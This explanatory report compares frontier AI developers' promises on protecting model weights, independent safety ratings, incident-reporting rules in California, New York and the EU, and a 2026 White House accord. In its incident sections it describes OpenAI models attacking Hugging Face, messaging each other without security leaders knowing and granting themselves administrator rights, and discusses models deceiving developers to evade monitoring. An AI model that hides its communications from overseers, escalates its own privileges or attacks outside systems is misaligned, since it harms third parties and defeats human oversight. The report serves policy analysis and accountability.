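Anthropic's ASL-3 promise does not cover attacks by states or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic broadened the insider exclusion on May 14, 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, by amending a footnote that had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, including a skilled employee who steals weights for money, but Anthropic's promise does not cover such an employee.

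Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, though the exclusions from those protections presumably still apply. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in creating new biological weapons or automate AI research. For the second kind of model, it also recommends controls that even the chief executive could not get around. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

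Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stopped to improve its security would fall behind careless ones, which would then set the pace. This is a reasonable worry about pausing development, but a less convincing reason not to protect one's own weights, because if the careful developer has the better model, a thief gains nothing from a rival's model being easier to steal. Still, RAND expected SL4 to require much greater sacrifices of convenience and productivity than the lower levels.

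Anthropic promises to research defences against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central logs of all important development work and have AI search them for threats. It treats the detailed goals in its published roadmap as targets rather than firm commitments, and will report its progress on them.

### What the other developers promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and lists model weight security among the subjects they share. The policies differ in how precisely they define an adequate defence.

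The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic, Google presents these levels partly as advice to the whole industry. Mitch and colleagues report that Google strengthened its security after judging that a version of Gemini was approaching its threshold for cyberattacks.

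OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last substantially rewritten in April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model needs security controls such as layered defences and restricted access. A model that reaches Critical, or that OpenAI expects to reach it, needs further protection during development, even if the company never releases it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* praised OpenAI for accepting that unreleased models may need more security than public ones, but found the details of the extra measures vague or missing. The extra measures would not apply to a dangerous research model below the Critical threshold.

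Meta's February 2025 framework allowed only a small number of experts to access the most dangerous models. Meta promised to protect these models against theft where technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition is a large loophole, because a company can describe almost any expensive measure as impracticable.

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained a more definite claim, that the company's security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker other than a state from stealing critical information about its models. Only a month earlier, a government worker had published a key to at least 52 xAI models. That key let people use the models, not copy their weights, so the leak does not directly refute the claim. But xAI has published little evidence that outsiders could use to test it.

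### Who checks these promises

Developers mostly assess themselves. Anthropic's policy goes further than most by requiring Risk Reports that describe the dangers of its models and the state of its defences. The company aims to have independent experts review these reports. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company and has no financial stake in it, has been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers.

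These reports can reveal failures that the company might otherwise have kept to itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's summary of the 186-page second report, notes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic had to revise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It deserves credit for disclosing this, but it had published its first Risk Report without noticing the gap. Reviewers who read only a company's report will tend to miss whatever the company has missed.

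Outsiders have found weaker checks at other developers. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the group that advises on safety. The institute asked Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and to clarify who could stop a release against the executives' wishes. It also recommended that Meta create a way to audit its framework.

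### What a security certificate shows

Companies often answer customers' questions about security with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For SOC 2, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the professional body for American accountants. The examination must cover security and can also cover other subjects, such as privacy. METR had a Type I report, which covers only the design of the controls. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

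ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company must identify its risks, decide how to treat them, assign responsibility and keep improving. An accredited body audits how the company does this and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. Anthropic's 2024 plans for ASL-3 included a council of executives that would follow this standard.

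Both give customers evidence that somebody has examined the company's procedures. An auditor might ask for a list of people who left last quarter and check whether the company closed their accounts. If several were still open, the auditor would record a failure that the company might otherwise never have noticed.

But the company decides which systems the audit covers. A certificate for a chatbot might leave out the research network where the developer tests new models. Auditors also examine samples, so they can easily miss one public storage folder among thousands. Neither scheme requires the auditor to simulate an attack by a state, and neither includes a specific test of how well model weights are protected. A company with both documents could be anywhere from SL1 to SL3 on RAND's scale.

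RAND's SL3 includes a much harder test, in which a well-funded outside team has access to the system's design and code and also plays the part of a dishonest employee. This gives better evidence about resistance to theft, but a developer has good reason not to publish the full results.

### What the independent ratings measure

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's index. For the July 2026 edition, seven specialists in AI and its governance graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They worked from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. The institute averaged the grades but kept each reviewer's grades confidential.

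| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The other two companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, each received a D-.

None of the six areas covers security alone. Several indicators relate to security, such as rewards for reporting flaws, user privacy protections and the reporting of serious incidents, but the reviewers weighed them together with matters like military contracts and public statements about regulation. Readers therefore cannot tell from the grades which company best protects its model weights.

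Anthropic scored 2.67 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December. By the next edition, it had published its own source code, left its content store open and learned that unauthorised people were using Claude Mythos Preview, yet its score fell by only 0.01. The reviewers may have set these lapses against improvements elsewhere. That edition stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, too early to reflect the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face.

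The panel includes David Krueger, whose campaign group has criticised OpenAI over that attack. A panel of people who worry about AI risk may grade more harshly than other experts would, but that alone would not explain why the companies' grades differ. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business customers that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

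*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by researchers connected with the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the companies' written policies. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54%, so existing practices could make up much of the shortfall. The researchers acknowledged that low scores might be natural in such a young field. They also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

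These percentages cover whole policies, of which security is only one part, and they measure what companies have written down. A developer's actual defences could therefore be much better or worse than its score suggests. Companies can also lower their own standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that the largest developers had weakened important commitments as their models grew more powerful.

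### Which incidents developers must report

Three sets of rules deal specifically with incidents involving the most capable models. Ordinary data protection law also applies, and it requires companies to report many leaks of personal information.

| Rules | Recipient of the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
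| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | The European Commission's AI Office | Two to 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm |

SB 53 is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose whistleblower rules protect some safety staff. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

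- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

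If a foreign state copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would apparently have no duty under the first category to tell California until somebody was hurt. By then California could do little to contain the copies. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act to follow California's definitions closely, so the Act's shorter deadline does not close this gap.

Another provision of SB 53, which may matter more for security, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. This makes some promises enforceable, but each company writes its own. Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments in a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so violating the policy does not necessarily break the law.

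The EU code covers theft more directly. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including the copying of its weights, within five days. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must also set a security goal that covers insiders as well as outside attackers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents whether or not they have signed. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026.

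### How the rules would apply to two cases

In 2023, an intruder at OpenAI read employees' technical discussions. OpenAI said the intruder did not reach its source code, and nobody suggested that the intruder copied weights or injured anyone. The intrusion would therefore not count as a critical safety incident in California or New York, and it would probably fall outside the EU rules too, since no model was involved. The rules do not cover the theft of training methods. If the same thing happened today, OpenAI could probably still keep it from the public and from all three authorities.

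The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 fits California's duty to report more closely, but the case is still difficult. Nobody was killed or injured, so the duty would depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI. They had exchanged messages without OpenAI's security leaders knowing and given themselves administrator rights. OpenAI could reply that it was running a hacking test, where such behaviour was to be expected. The state could answer that the test was designed to provoke attacks on practice targets, not on OpenAI's own controls. The state would also have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

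The deadline would depend on what counts as discovery. OpenAI learned on July 20 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so counting from that date, it would have had until August 4 to report to California. If discovery came on July 5, when staff found that someone had taken over the package store, the deadline would have been July 20, a week after the attack ended. Counting from July 5, a 72-hour rule like New York's would have required a report by July 8, three days before the models began to break into Hugging Face. This assumes that OpenAI had recognised the takeover as a reportable incident, which it evidently had not.

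Under the EU code, OpenAI would have had five days from July 20 to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It announced its role publicly after one day, so it could have met that deadline. It is less clear whether the duty applied, because the main model was for internal research and OpenAI had not offered it to customers in Europe. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders cannot use a records request to find out whether OpenAI filed one there.

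A deadline that starts with discovery also rewards companies that do not look for incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that every European reporting duty begins only when a company knows of an incident. Anthropic did not find a January break-in until August 2026, and few other developers could afford such a search. A rule requiring developers to keep good logs and check them regularly would address this better than a shorter deadline.

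OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. Such a law would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring proof of injury or catastrophic risk, but it would not cover a human intruder who reads research discussions.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord is not limited to future technology.

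Officials met the six companies in early December and set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that reviews by the companies' boards are also scheduled for January.

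Each company will choose its auditor a month before the deadline for the standards. The auditor can start by learning how the company works, but cannot give a meaningful verdict until it knows which standards the company has to meet. If the standards require security tests for model weights, some auditors may lack the skills to carry them out.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from a rule that favoured firms like hers. Her question is still a good one, because a developer that selects and pays its own auditor can replace one that finds too many problems, and customers cannot easily tell a demanding audit from a lenient one.

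Mitch and colleagues studied seven American systems for enforcing security, in industries such as nuclear power, health care and payment cards. They concluded that such a system needs a capable body to lead it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or other means of enforcement. A government task force backs the accord, which will soon have auditors. It does not yet have requirements, and because it is voluntary, a company that ignores any it sets would face embarrassment but apparently no fine.

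The researchers compared four approaches and expected self-regulation to achieve the least security. They expected binding government standards to achieve the most, but at the greatest cost to industry. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning the accord into binding regulation. That regulation would cover DeepSeek and Mistral only if the government extended it beyond the six companies that signed the accord.
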